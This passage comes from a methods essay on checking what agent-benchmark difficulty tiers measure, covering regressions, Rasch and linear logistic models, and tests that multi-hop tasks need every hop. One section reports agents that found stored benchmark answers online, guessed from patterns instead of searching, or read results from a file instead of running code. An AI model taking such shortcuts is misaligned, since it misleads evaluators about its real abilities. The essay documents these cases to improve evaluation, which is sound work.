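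This looks like a failure of reasoning, but the evidence comes from only one unfamiliar mechanism, and the paper acknowledges that the switch's appearance, a circle on a tile, might be the problem. Familiarity can also hurt performance. Claude Opus 5.5 tried 570 times to pick up a key from the next cell, which is the rule in MiniGrid, the software the researchers used to build the mazes. These mazes require the agent to stand on the key, and it tried to pick one up that way only seven times.

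An earlier test in the same paper raises another doubt. On 15 other mazes, the three older models solved 27 of 45 runs with the standard instructions and 25 of 45 when the instructions also explained how each mechanism worked. If discovering the mechanisms had been the main obstacle, the explanation should have helped. However, the agents in that test also received a text description of the current state, which the main evaluation did not include. Without that description, they solved only 5 runs.

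A more direct test would add the explanation to the main evaluation's mazes with switches. If agents then solved them, the obstacle would have been working out what a switch does. If they still failed, the researchers would need to check how well the agents see the maze and carry out their plans.

### Why the leading cause depends on the range

The maze paper also uses regressions to compare possible causes of failure. Because the older models solved so few mazes, the regressions predict progress, which is how much closer an agent got to the goal, measured in required actions. Each regression includes one feature of the maze and which model was used. R-squared is the share of the variation in progress that the regression accounts for.

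| Runs included | R-squared, path length | R-squared, number of gates |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.171 | 0.122 |
| The 69 on mazes of 45 actions or fewer | 0.012 | 0.255 |

Path length seems more important than gates across all the mazes, but gates seem far more important on the shorter ones. Both results can be right because R-squared depends on how much a feature varies in the sample.

Suppose every ten extra actions lower progress by two percentage points. Length would then produce differences of up to 16 points across mazes of 20 to 100 actions, but only up to 5 points across mazes of 20 to 45 actions. R-squared depends on the square of this spread, so length would account for only about a tenth as much variation in the shorter mazes, even though each extra action would lower progress by the same amount.

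Gates may also look less important in long mazes because the older models made so little progress there that a gate couldn't lower their scores much further. On mazes of 61 actions or more, their average progress was 0.07, where 1 means reaching the goal.

The ranking also depends on which agents are tested. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, path length accounted for less than 2% of the variation in progress, even with all 50 mazes included. In a regression that held path length fixed, a switch and gate lowered progress by 0.57 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.38 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the older models. These estimates are more useful than a ranking by R-squared because they show how much a mechanism lowers progress at a given length. Designers should report them with the range of lengths and the models they tested.

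### Keeping the problem and changing the interaction

Designers can also keep the problem the same and change how much interaction it takes. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *GSM-Agent* with grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They separated each question from the facts needed to answer it, wrote each fact into a longer document and put the documents in a searchable database. The model either receives all the relevant documents with the question or has to search for them.

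The arithmetic is the same in both conditions. GPT-5 solved 66.8% of the problems when it had to search, about 33 percentage points fewer than when it had the documents. Some models lost up to 80 points. These gaps may be overstated because Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved with the documents supplied, which removed faulty problems but also favoured the condition without searching.

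An agent that has to search takes extra steps, and it also has to work out which facts are missing, decide whether a document concerns the right person and time, and judge when it has enough information. The gap therefore reflects both the added interaction and the added reasoning.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Average searches | Runs that found every relevant document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5 | 13.3 | 53 |
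| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 10.0 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 | 2.9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 8 |

In this table, the models that searched more also solved more problems, but the choice of searches seems to matter more than their number. When Zhu and colleagues prompted three other models to continue whenever they tried to stop, the extra searches improved accuracy only a little. GPT-5 solved at least 14% of the problems without finding every relevant document, so some questions probably need fewer facts than their designers intended.

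Experiments can also change the interaction by making the tools unreliable. On AgentCE-Bench, Yang and colleagues made 10% or 30% of Qwen3.5-122B's tool calls fail at random. Scores fell, especially on tasks with many slots and decoys, even though the planning problems were the same. If tasks with many decoys really are more sensitive to failed calls, one explanation is that they need more calls, which would mean that decoys add length.

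Interaction can also take the form of conversation, as in tau-squared-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer played by another language model. Yang and colleagues report that its telecom tasks take 59.6 steps on average, compared with 26.6 for its retail tasks. Three models scored about 34–49% on telecom and 74–79% on retail. This comparison can't show that longer conversations lowered the scores, because the two sets of tasks also differ in subject and company rules. A solo condition makes a better comparison because the agent works on the same telecom problem without a customer. It uses the customer's information and controls directly, so any remaining failures cannot come from the conversation.

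The running benchmark could supply the needed records with each question, so that every task took one interaction. If the model then solved 95% of tasks in every tier, searching would explain the original drop. If it solved 95% of easy and medium tasks but only 73% of hard ones, the hard questions would be more difficult even without searching. Each question should come with the same number of records, including irrelevant ones where needed, because longer prompts can lower accuracy by themselves.

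### Taking the tools away

A different test is to remove a tool without supplying the information it provides. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* used this test to check its difficulty levels. Scores fell sharply from easy to hard tasks for both strong and weak models, from 82.8% to 21.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 37.0% to 6.3% for Qwen3-1.7B.

This result cannot come from a difference in the number of hops. Fifteen of the benchmark's 18 task types have one hop at every level, and the other three have a chain of three. The designers made tasks harder in other ways:

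| What the model must judge | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it can do the calculation | Add 20 and 20 | Multiply two numbers in the billions |
| Whether it knows the fact | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of a treaty the designers invented |
| Whether it can follow the procedure | The output of a program that adds 2 and 3 | The output of a program that repeats a calculation 20 times |

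A model cannot work out the date of an invented treaty by reasoning, but it can find the date with a single tool lookup. The test therefore confirms that hard tasks usually require a tool, which is what the designers wanted to establish, because their benchmark measures whether agents recognise when they need one. The same results would be poor evidence that harder tasks require more complex reasoning.

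In the running benchmark, a model without its search tool would have no information about order 1182, so it would fail nearly every task in every tier. The tiers would look equal in this test even if their reasoning demands were very different.

### Changing how much the model reasons

If harder tiers require more reasoning, letting a model reason for longer should help more on those tiers. But longer reasoning might also help more there just by making each routine step more reliable. If longer reasoning raised the per-step success rate in the running benchmark from 0.90 to 0.95, accuracy would rise from 81% to 90% on easy tasks and from 48% to 70% on hard ones, with the larger gain due entirely to the hard tasks' length.

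InteractBench, the programming benchmark that requires programs to find hidden information, avoids part of this problem. The model writes a complete program before the first query, and the program makes all the queries. In one example, the program has to find the third zero in a hidden list of eight zeros and ones by asking for the sum of any stretch of the list. It can keep halving the part of the list that might contain the answer. This takes about three queries for eight numbers and 20 for a million, but the code is almost the same. More queries do not give the model more chances to make a mistake, although harder problems may still need longer programs.

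Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B with and without explicit reasoning, and compared the two versions of each model to isolate the effect of reasoning. Designers can make the same comparison at each tier. A larger gain from reasoning on harder problems would support the claim that the tiers track reasoning, provided that neither version scores close to 0% or 100%. That condition can be difficult to meet on the hard problems, where several models scored zero.

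A benefit from reasoning can also be too small to detect. In the preliminary maze tests, the number of solved runs rose from 27 to 30 out of 45 with extended thinking turned on, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### More rules in UltraHorizon

Some experiments change only one setting but affect both length and reasoning. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on long tasks in which they must discover hidden rules. In one environment, an agent explores a grid of letters and must work out what each letter does. For example, one letter adds or removes points depending on whether the agent's step count is divisible by three.

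To find out whether low scores came from difficult reasoning or from the length of the task, Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules from one to five. The model GLM-4.5 could explore for as long as it wanted. Its score was the percentage of the rules it identified, so multiplying the score by the number of rules gives the average number it found:

| Hidden rules | Score (%) | Average number of rules identified | Average tool calls |
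|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 0.34 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.28 | 69.9 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 0.28 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 0.28 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 0.28 | 88.0 |

(The paper leaves the tool-call figures unlabelled, but they fit its description of calls increasing with the number of rules.)

Luo and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with sustaining reasoning and memory over long tasks, not with inferring individual rules. Yet the model found nearly the same number of rules whether there were two or five. Beyond two rules, the score fell only because the researchers divided that number by a larger total. The scores match 11 correct rules in 32 runs with one hidden rule, and nine in 32 runs in every other setting. If those were the counts, the drop from 11 to nine could also be due to chance.

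The chance of identifying any particular rule fell, but the experiment does not show why. Each added rule requires another inference as well as more exploration. The model also explored less for each rule, with its tool calls falling from about 46 per rule to 18. It may have stopped before it had enough evidence, which would be a different problem from losing track of a long task.

Two experiments would separate these explanations. The designers could keep one hidden rule but make its letter rarer, so the agent would have to walk further to see the same number of examples. They could also keep five letters but tell the agent what four of them do, which would reduce the number of inferences without changing the grid.

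### Longer tasks with more parts

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, control length more directly, using a measure that is the same as required length. They lengthen tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining independent tasks. But they do so by increasing what they call compositional depth, the number of nested goals or decisions, so length and complexity still rise together.

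The steepest early drop was in a robotics simulation, where a model writes a plan for two robot arms that move coloured cubes:

| Model | Shortest tasks (%) | Second level (%) | Third level (%) | Longest tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6 | 40.7 | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3 | 25.9 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks per level, each run three times. Even with so few tasks, the drop is larger than compounding the failure rate on the shortest tasks would produce. If the four levels contained one, two, three and four independent parts, and GPT-5-mini completed each part as reliably as it completes the shortest tasks, it would still solve about 74% of the longest ones. The added parts may be harder, or combining parts may create new problems.

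Designers can join two tasks to help tell whether length or reasoning makes them hard. They would measure how often an agent completes each part alone. If it completes each part 90% of the time, it should complete both about 81% of the time. A score of 60% would suggest that combining the parts adds difficulty. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to check whether it knocked over one object while stacking others. To find out whether the added difficulty comes from coordinating the parts or just from writing a longer plan, the designers would also need a single task that takes as many actions as the two parts together.

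## Predicting each task's difficulty from its features

Designers can also learn more from their existing tasks by estimating how hard each one is, then testing which task features predict that difficulty.

### What three averages leave out

If tasks within a tier differ in hops, required length or number of records, their individual results can help distinguish between rival explanations of a drop, but averaging across the tier loses that evidence.

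Two agents can also have similar accuracy on a tier but fail different tasks in it. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding and repairing security flaws in 250 software projects. The four best agents had success rates within three percentage points of one another. Yet over four attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved.

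### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, places agents and tasks on one scale. Each agent has an ability, θ, and each task has an item difficulty, b:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An agent's probability of success is the logistic function of its ability minus the task's difficulty, θ − b, so this difference is the log-odds of success. An agent has a 50% chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher, and a 27% chance if it is one unit lower.

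Software finds the agent abilities and task difficulties that best fit a table of passes and failures. The estimates account for which agents attempted which tasks. If a strong group and a weak group each solve half of their tasks, the strong group's tasks must be harder. The designers of the running benchmark would need results from many more agents to estimate each task's difficulty.

### Splitting difficulty into features

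The Rasch model estimates how difficult a task is but not why. In 1973, Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, which treats b as a weighted sum of the task's features:

b = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A feature is usually the number of times a task requires some operation, as *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* explains. The feature's weight is how much difficulty each use of that operation adds.

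Suppose each hop adds 0.2, each required interaction adds 0.1, a counterfactual step adds 0.4, and the constant is zero. (These weights are chosen for easy arithmetic, not fitted to the running benchmark's accuracies.) The three sample tasks would have these difficulties:

| Task | Hops | Required length | Counterfactual steps | Difficulty, b | Chance of success if θ = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
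| Easy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 79% |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 67% |
| Hard | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.3 | 35% |

Very different weights would produce exactly the same difficulties, because required length in this benchmark is always one more than the number of hops. The next table keeps the counterfactual weight at 0.4 and adds a fourth task, which asks for the warehouses that shipped three unrelated orders. That task takes four interactions, but no lookup depends on another, so its longest chain is one hop.

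| Explanation | Constant | Weight per hop | Weight per interaction | b of easy, medium and hard tasks | b of three unrelated lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops and length | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4, 1.0, 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Length only | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4, 1.0, 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Hops only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4, 1.0, 2.3 | 0.4 |

Testing more agents on the original three kinds of task could never separate these explanations. A few tasks of the fourth kind could.

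The counterfactual weight also depends on how the designers include length in the sum. Suppose every interaction succeeds 90% of the time and counterfactual reasoning causes no failures. By the compounding formula, the log-odds of success fall by 0.80 between two and four interactions, or 0.40 per interaction. Between four and seven they fall by 0.73, or 0.24 per interaction. A model that assumes a constant drop of 0.40 per interaction therefore predicts too large a drop on the hard tasks. The counterfactual step then gets a weight of −0.47 to offset the error, as if it made tasks easier. If the designers use the logarithm of length instead, the weight is 0.08, much closer to the true value of zero. They should therefore check that their conclusion holds under both versions.

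### Construct representation and nomothetic span

In 1983, the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two aspects of a test's validity. The first, construct representation, concerns what the tasks demand. A test has it if the features that should make tasks difficult do predict their difficulty. The second, nomothetic span, concerns how scores on the test relate to scores on other tests.

*Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* reports evidence of both construct representation and nomothetic span. People had to work out the rule behind a series of numbers. The evidence of construct representation is that series requiring one arithmetic operation had an average difficulty of −0.70, while those requiring two had an average of 1.28. A person whose ability lies midway between these averages would have a 73% chance of solving a one-operation series of average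 difficulty and a 27% chance of solving a two-operation one. The evidence of nomothetic span is that people's scores correlated at 0.70, after a correction for measurement error, with their scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that uses figures.

In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested a more detailed theory. They listed five mental operations in advance, such as noticing that two series alternate, and generated puzzles that combined them. All five operations predicted difficulty.

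The claim that harder tiers need more reasoning is about what makes the hard tasks hard, so it requires construct representation. A correlation between an agent's hard-tier score and its score on another reasoning benchmark would be weak support, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) found this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Across 1,000 models, ability in science, technology and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects. Scores on a long copying task might also correlate with scores on a reasoning benchmark.

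### How much fit to expect by chance

*A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* (Baghaei and Hohensinn, 2017) describes two common checks of Fischer's model. One is a statistical test of whether the features account for difficulty as well as separate Rasch estimates for each task do. The model almost always fails this test, because a short list of features rarely accounts for everything that makes a task difficult. In *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task*, it failed even though the difficulties it predicted correlated at 0.94 with the Rasch estimates.

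Researchers tend to check these predictions by correlating predicted difficulty with measured difficulty, but even meaningless features can produce a high correlation. Baghaei and Hohensinn took two English tests and replaced the features that experts had identified with random zeros and ones. The average correlation was still between 0.50 and 0.55, because five or six adjustable weights can fit much of the random variation among about 20 questions.

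For the listening test, the experts' features gave a correlation of 0.85, well above the threshold of about 0.71 that only 5% of random sets exceeded. For the reading test, they gave 0.72, but more than 5% of random sets did better. Designers can run the same comparison with their own features, or test the weights on tasks they did not use for fitting.

### Predicting the difficulty of agent tasks

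In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to four programming benchmarks. They estimated each task's difficulty with the Rasch model, then predicted it from 15 features and from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the task's text. Language models rated each task on the 15 features, which included the logical reasoning and specialist knowledge required and the complexity of the solution.

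They measured fit by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Benchmark | Using only each agent's average success | Adding predicted task difficulty | Using difficulty estimated from all the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
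| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

These predictions were for tasks left out of the fitting. When Ge and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the best set of features reached 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO.

The features help predict which tasks agents will fail. But the results measure how well all the features predict together, so they don't show whether the reasoning rating adds anything beyond length. The model that rated most of the features also saw each task's tests and reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, it also saw the benchmark's easy, medium or hard label, so its ratings there aren't an independent check of those labels.

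*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* shows that AUC can make difficulty predictions look better than they are. In its data, predicting that every task was equally hard still gave an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The paper instead uses a rank correlation (0 means no relation, 1 means the same order) to measure how well the predictions rank tasks within a benchmark. It covers 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, with results from 497 agents.

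| Features used | Rank correlation, benchmarks used in fitting | Rank correlation, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's text | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embeddings | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Uncertainty of a small language model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The uncertainty feature comes from another model's written reasoning about the task. The small model processes this text and calculates the uncertainty of its next-word prediction at each point.

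Some of the predictive power seems to come from patterns specific to particular benchmarks. In a comparison of fitting methods, a random forest, which is a flexible method, did best on familiar benchmarks, at 0.48, and worst on new ones, at 0.13. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.45 and 0.30. The weak result for text length is little evidence about the effect of how many steps a task requires, since a one-line instruction can take hundreds of interactions to carry out.

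### The MMLU audit

Paquin and Jain's audit of MMLU comes closer to testing whether reasoning features predict difficulty, although MMLU's questions are not agent tasks. They estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 questions from the results of 1,000 models, using an extension of the Rasch model that lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. They used fixed rules to calculate nine features from each question's text. One, meant to measure reasoning depth, is the length of the longest chain of linked operations in the question. Another is the share of words that are names.

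Together, the nine features predicted only 3.3% of the variation in difficulty on questions left out of the fitting. A language model's embedding of the whole question, including the answer options, predicted 12.7%, and the subject alone predicted 13.5%. Difficulty rose with reasoning depth, but by almost the same amount in technical subjects as in the others.

Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU's overall score mainly reflects factual recall. But the features leave most of the difficulty unexplained and can't establish what that part consists of.

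The depth feature may also partly measure length. Paquin and Jain tested it on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, where its correlation with the number of calculation steps was 0.155 after they controlled for problem length. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it did not track human difficulty ratings once they controlled for length. A related feature, the number of operations in an MMLU question, had a correlation of 0.985 with the question's length, so the two were practically the same measurement.

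Paquin and Jain also tried to estimate the weights and difficulties in a single step, as Fischer's model does, with an extra term for each question's unexplained difficulty. The results were unstable, and two of the nine differences between technical and other subjects changed sign when they ran the fitting procedure for longer. They attribute the instability to the extra terms, which can absorb variation that the features would otherwise explain. They do not report the estimated weights.

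### Human time and human labels

Tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for agents. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work, BRIDGE, which found that item difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Each doubling of human time therefore adds about the same difficulty, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

Item difficulty is only loosely related to the time people take on individual tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between the two on 1,676 tasks, and 0.46 on benchmarks left out of the fitting. Even a strong correlation would not favour the reasoning explanation, since people can be slow for other reasons.

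Human labels are even less reliable. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for the questions in six sets, using the results of more than 4,000 language models on each set. They compared these difficulties with school grades, expert ratings, the kind of thinking a question requires, and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

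Kordi and colleagues' difficulty estimates did carry over to newer models. Qwen3 models, which they had not used for the estimates, became steadily less accurate from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest. So item difficulty was real and fairly stable in these datasets, but the human labels mostly did not predict it. Agent tasks may differ, since the questions in all six datasets need no tools.

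### What item difficulty absorbs

Item difficulty includes everything that makes agents fail a task, so broken tasks look hard. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* describes two SWE-bench Verified tasks whose features predicted the same, nearly average difficulty, but agents solved one 9% of the time and the other 72%. These differences from the prediction didn't come from the reasoning required. The first task's description leaves out information that a solution needs, and OpenAI had cited the second as a sign that models had seen the problem in training.

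Wrong stored answers have the same effect. In Paquin and Jain's estimates, MMLU questions that reviewers had flagged as faulty had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the other reviewed questions.

Strict grading also raises b. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of passing each of a task's checks, independently of the others. If the task has one check, the agent's log-odds of success are 3.9. If it must pass all of 60 checks, roughly as in HarveyAI-Lab, its chance of success is 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%, and its log-odds are −0.9. The task's difficulty has risen by almost five units, although no single requirement is harder to meet.

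The estimates also depend on which models produced the results. When Paquin and Jain estimated MMLU difficulties separately from 99 early models and 606 recent ones, the two sets correlated at 0.83. Random error alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97, so some questions had become easier or harder relative to the rest. After matching for overall ability, 30% to 45% of questions were also noticeably easier or harder for three other model families than for Llama models.

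### Prediction and cause

A feature can predict difficulty accurately without causing it. In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) gave five models 607 new mathematics problems. Failure had a rank correlation of 0.28 with problem length and 0.32 with the length of the author's solution. They estimate that doubling solution length goes with a failure rate about 9 percentage points higher. A longer solution may mean that the problem needs more reasoning, or only that its author explains every step. Cabrera and colleagues treat length as a possible confounder rather than a cause.

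A feature's weight can also change with the sample. In the maze study, path length mattered most across all the mazes, but gates mattered most in the short ones. Ge and colleagues suggest testing what causes difficulty by creating versions of a task that differ in only one respect.

### A result that would support the tiers

The tiers would be well supported if their reasoning features kept their weight in a model that also included length, on tasks and agents the designers had not used for fitting. In the running benchmark, the designers would first add unrelated lookups, long factual questions and short counterfactual ones, so that hops, length and counterfactual steps no longer rise together. They would also remove broken tasks and grade every tier equally strictly.

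They would then estimate difficulties from one group of agents and fit two models to some of the tasks, one using only length and the other also using hops and counterfactual steps. Next, they would estimate the remaining tasks' difficulties from a second group of agents and check which model predicted them better. Suppose length alone predicts 25% of the variation in difficulty. If adding hops and counterfactual steps raises this to 40%, and refitting the model to the new results still gives both features clearly positive weights, they predict some of the variation that length does not. If the figure stays near 25%, the tiers may measure little more than length.

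The tasks left out should come from different templates, because tasks that share a template share most of their features and quirks. Questions in the same MMLU subject are also similar to each other. Paquin and Jain tested whether their features predicted difficulty in the same way in technical and other subjects. The p-value for the difference was about 10⁻²⁵ when they treated every question as independent evidence, but 0.06 when they allowed for this similarity. The example benchmark has 300 tasks, but if each tier uses a single template, they provide only three combinations of features.

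The result would also depend on counting the features correctly. If an agent can answer a task labelled as six hops after only two, the task's hop count is wrong, and the estimated weight for hops will be unreliable.

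## Checking that multi-hop tasks need every hop

A task's hop count is usually the number of hops its designer intended, but an agent may find a shorter route. If it does, the task is easier than its tier suggests, and a correct answer is not evidence that the agent can follow the full chain of hops.

### Ways to skip a hop

An agent can sometimes skip a hop because only one candidate in the documents is the right type of answer. Suppose an agent has ten documents and is asked which city the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in. If only one document mentions a birthplace, the agent can answer "Copenhagen" without working out who the architect was. The question's wording can also make a hop unnecessary. A medium question in GraphDancer that asks who wrote both of two papers implies that they share an author, so the agent needs only one lookup if the first paper has a single author.

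A single page may also hold the whole chain, so DeepResearch-9K limits how many consecutive links one source may contain. In the running benchmark, some order records might include the manager's phone extension, copied from the manager's record. An agent could then need only one lookup to finish a medium task that asks for that extension.

The same task also states the path to the answer, from order to warehouse to manager. The agent still has to make each lookup, but it doesn't have to work out which ones to make. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) calls this path hinting. It also describes specification hinting, where a question lists so many attributes of the answer that only one candidate fits. One example asks for a radio presenter at a named station who used to play football and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a 2007 Labor candidate. An agent may find him by searching for a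 few of these attributes together.

A model may also have memorized the answer during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

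### Finding the answer key online

An agent with web access can skip every hop by finding the benchmark's own answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for this kind of behaviour. The search found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in which an agent had located the stored answer on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face or in an online research paper. Other agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search.

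The logs also revealed a leak in the official example agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent came with a file of worked examples that included some of the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after spending about $1,000 on runs, and discarded the results.

You can't tell from a pass-or-fail score whether an agent skipped steps the task was meant to require. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of such shortcuts, including agents that were supposed to reproduce a figure by running code but read the result from a text file.

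Leaks can be common and still have little effect on a benchmark's overall score. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They estimate that leaks raised scores by at most 4% across six medical benchmarks. One reason may be that the agent could already answer many of the questions, since it scored 72% on MedMCQA with web search turned off. The estimate assumes that leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard, which may not be true.

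Designers can block known sources of leaked answers. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su et al., 2026) filters out dataset-hosting pages, along with web addresses and search queries that contain a benchmark's name. This filtering doesn't prevent a model from using answers it remembers.

### Answering with no tools

The easiest check is to remove the tools and see which tasks the model still solves. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with six models on four benchmarks, including GAIA and BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. Without tools, the models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of each benchmark in at least one of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp. The figures would be lower with one attempt per question, but they show that these tasks don't always require a search. The tasks may still require reasoning, because a model can combine facts it remembers.

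One way to keep models from answering from memory is to ask about recent events. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. All 11 models tested scored below 2% without tools. With search, they scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People using web search solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions are probably not much harder to research. This method becomes less effective as newer models train on those events.

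A model without tools would fail the example benchmark's medium tasks even if the order records contained that contact number, so the designers need a second check to detect this shortcut.

### Answering with one document

The second check gives the model the question and one supporting document at a time. It dates back to work on HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset whose questions were meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min et al., 2019) showed that a model reading each paragraph separately did about as well as systems designed to combine them. In response, MuSiQue (2022) chained single-hop questions together and kept a chain only if each later question depended on an earlier answer.

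Suppose the designers of the running benchmark find that the order record alone is enough for 40 of the 100 medium tasks. Those tasks are really easy tasks, so the model should solve about 81% of them. Its accuracy on the other 60 then follows from the overall score:

(0.66 − 0.40 × 0.81) / 0.60 = 0.56

| Medium tasks | Number | Accuracy | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup is enough | 40 | 81% | about 32 |
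| The chain is necessary | 60 | 56% | about 34 |
| All | 100 | 66% | 66 |

Nearly half of the model's successes on the medium tier would then not be evidence that it can follow a chain. The shortcuts would also have hidden part of a real drop in accuracy, which is 25 percentage points from easy tasks to true chains rather than 15. If 40% of the hard tasks had the same flaw, accuracy without the flawed tasks would be 81% on the easy tier, 56% on the medium tier and 26% on the hard tier.

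Removing the shortcuts also affects the length explanation. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, tasks with four interactions should succeed about 66% of the time. A success rate of 56% would therefore suggest that steps in a true chain are harder than steps in an easy task. But with only 60 tasks, the 95% interval around 56% is about plus or minus 13 points, which includes 66%.

### Removing each fact in turn

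A chain may pass the one-document check and still contain an unnecessary hop. For example, a three-hop question might be answerable from the first and third facts alone. To find such cases, designers give the model the whole chain of evidence, confirm that it answers correctly, then remove one fact at a time. If the model still answers correctly without a fact, that hop is unnecessary, at least for that model.

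A failure after documents are removed is harder to interpret. *LiveBrowseComp* ran a related experiment in which agents could search a fixed library of documents, but the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answer. The six models solved 6.2% of questions on average, compared with 26.1% without tools. MiniMax M2.5 scored 8.0% with search and 44.5% without tools. The models could answer many of these questions from memory, but fruitless searching led them away from the right answer, so their failures alone don't show that the documents were necessary.

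The benchmark's designers could change a fact instead of removing it. They could assign the warehouse a different manager and see whether the agent's answer changes to the new manager's extension. An agent that relies on the contact number in the order record would keep giving the old extension.

### Asking the hops separately

The first three checks test whether a task needs its hops. A fourth tests whether the agent can combine them. The designers split each chain into single questions: which warehouse shipped order 1182, who manages that warehouse, and what is that person's extension? They then calculate:

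composition rate = tasks with every hop and the chain right / tasks with every hop right

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) measures how often a model gets a multi-hop question wrong when it can answer every sub-question correctly. The paper calls this rate the compositionality gap. It was roughly 40% in GPT-3 models and didn't shrink as the models grew.

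Random mistakes can also produce a gap, even when an agent has no trouble combining facts. Suppose an agent gets one lookup in ten wrong at random. In 100 medium tasks, it would answer all three single questions correctly in about 73, since 0.9³ is 73%. It would complete the chain in only about 53 of those 73, because it has to repeat the three lookups and again has a 73% chance of getting them all right. That is a gap of 27%. Designers should therefore ask each single question several times and compare the chain's accuracy with the product of the hops' success rates.

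If an agent often completes a chain but fails one of its hops when given that hop alone, the task probably has a shortcut.

### WebDetective

These older tests gave models a fixed set of paragraphs or no documents. An agent that searches the web chooses its own documents, so designers also need to control what it can find. *Demystifying Deep Search* introduces WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions that does this by using a modified copy of Wikipedia.

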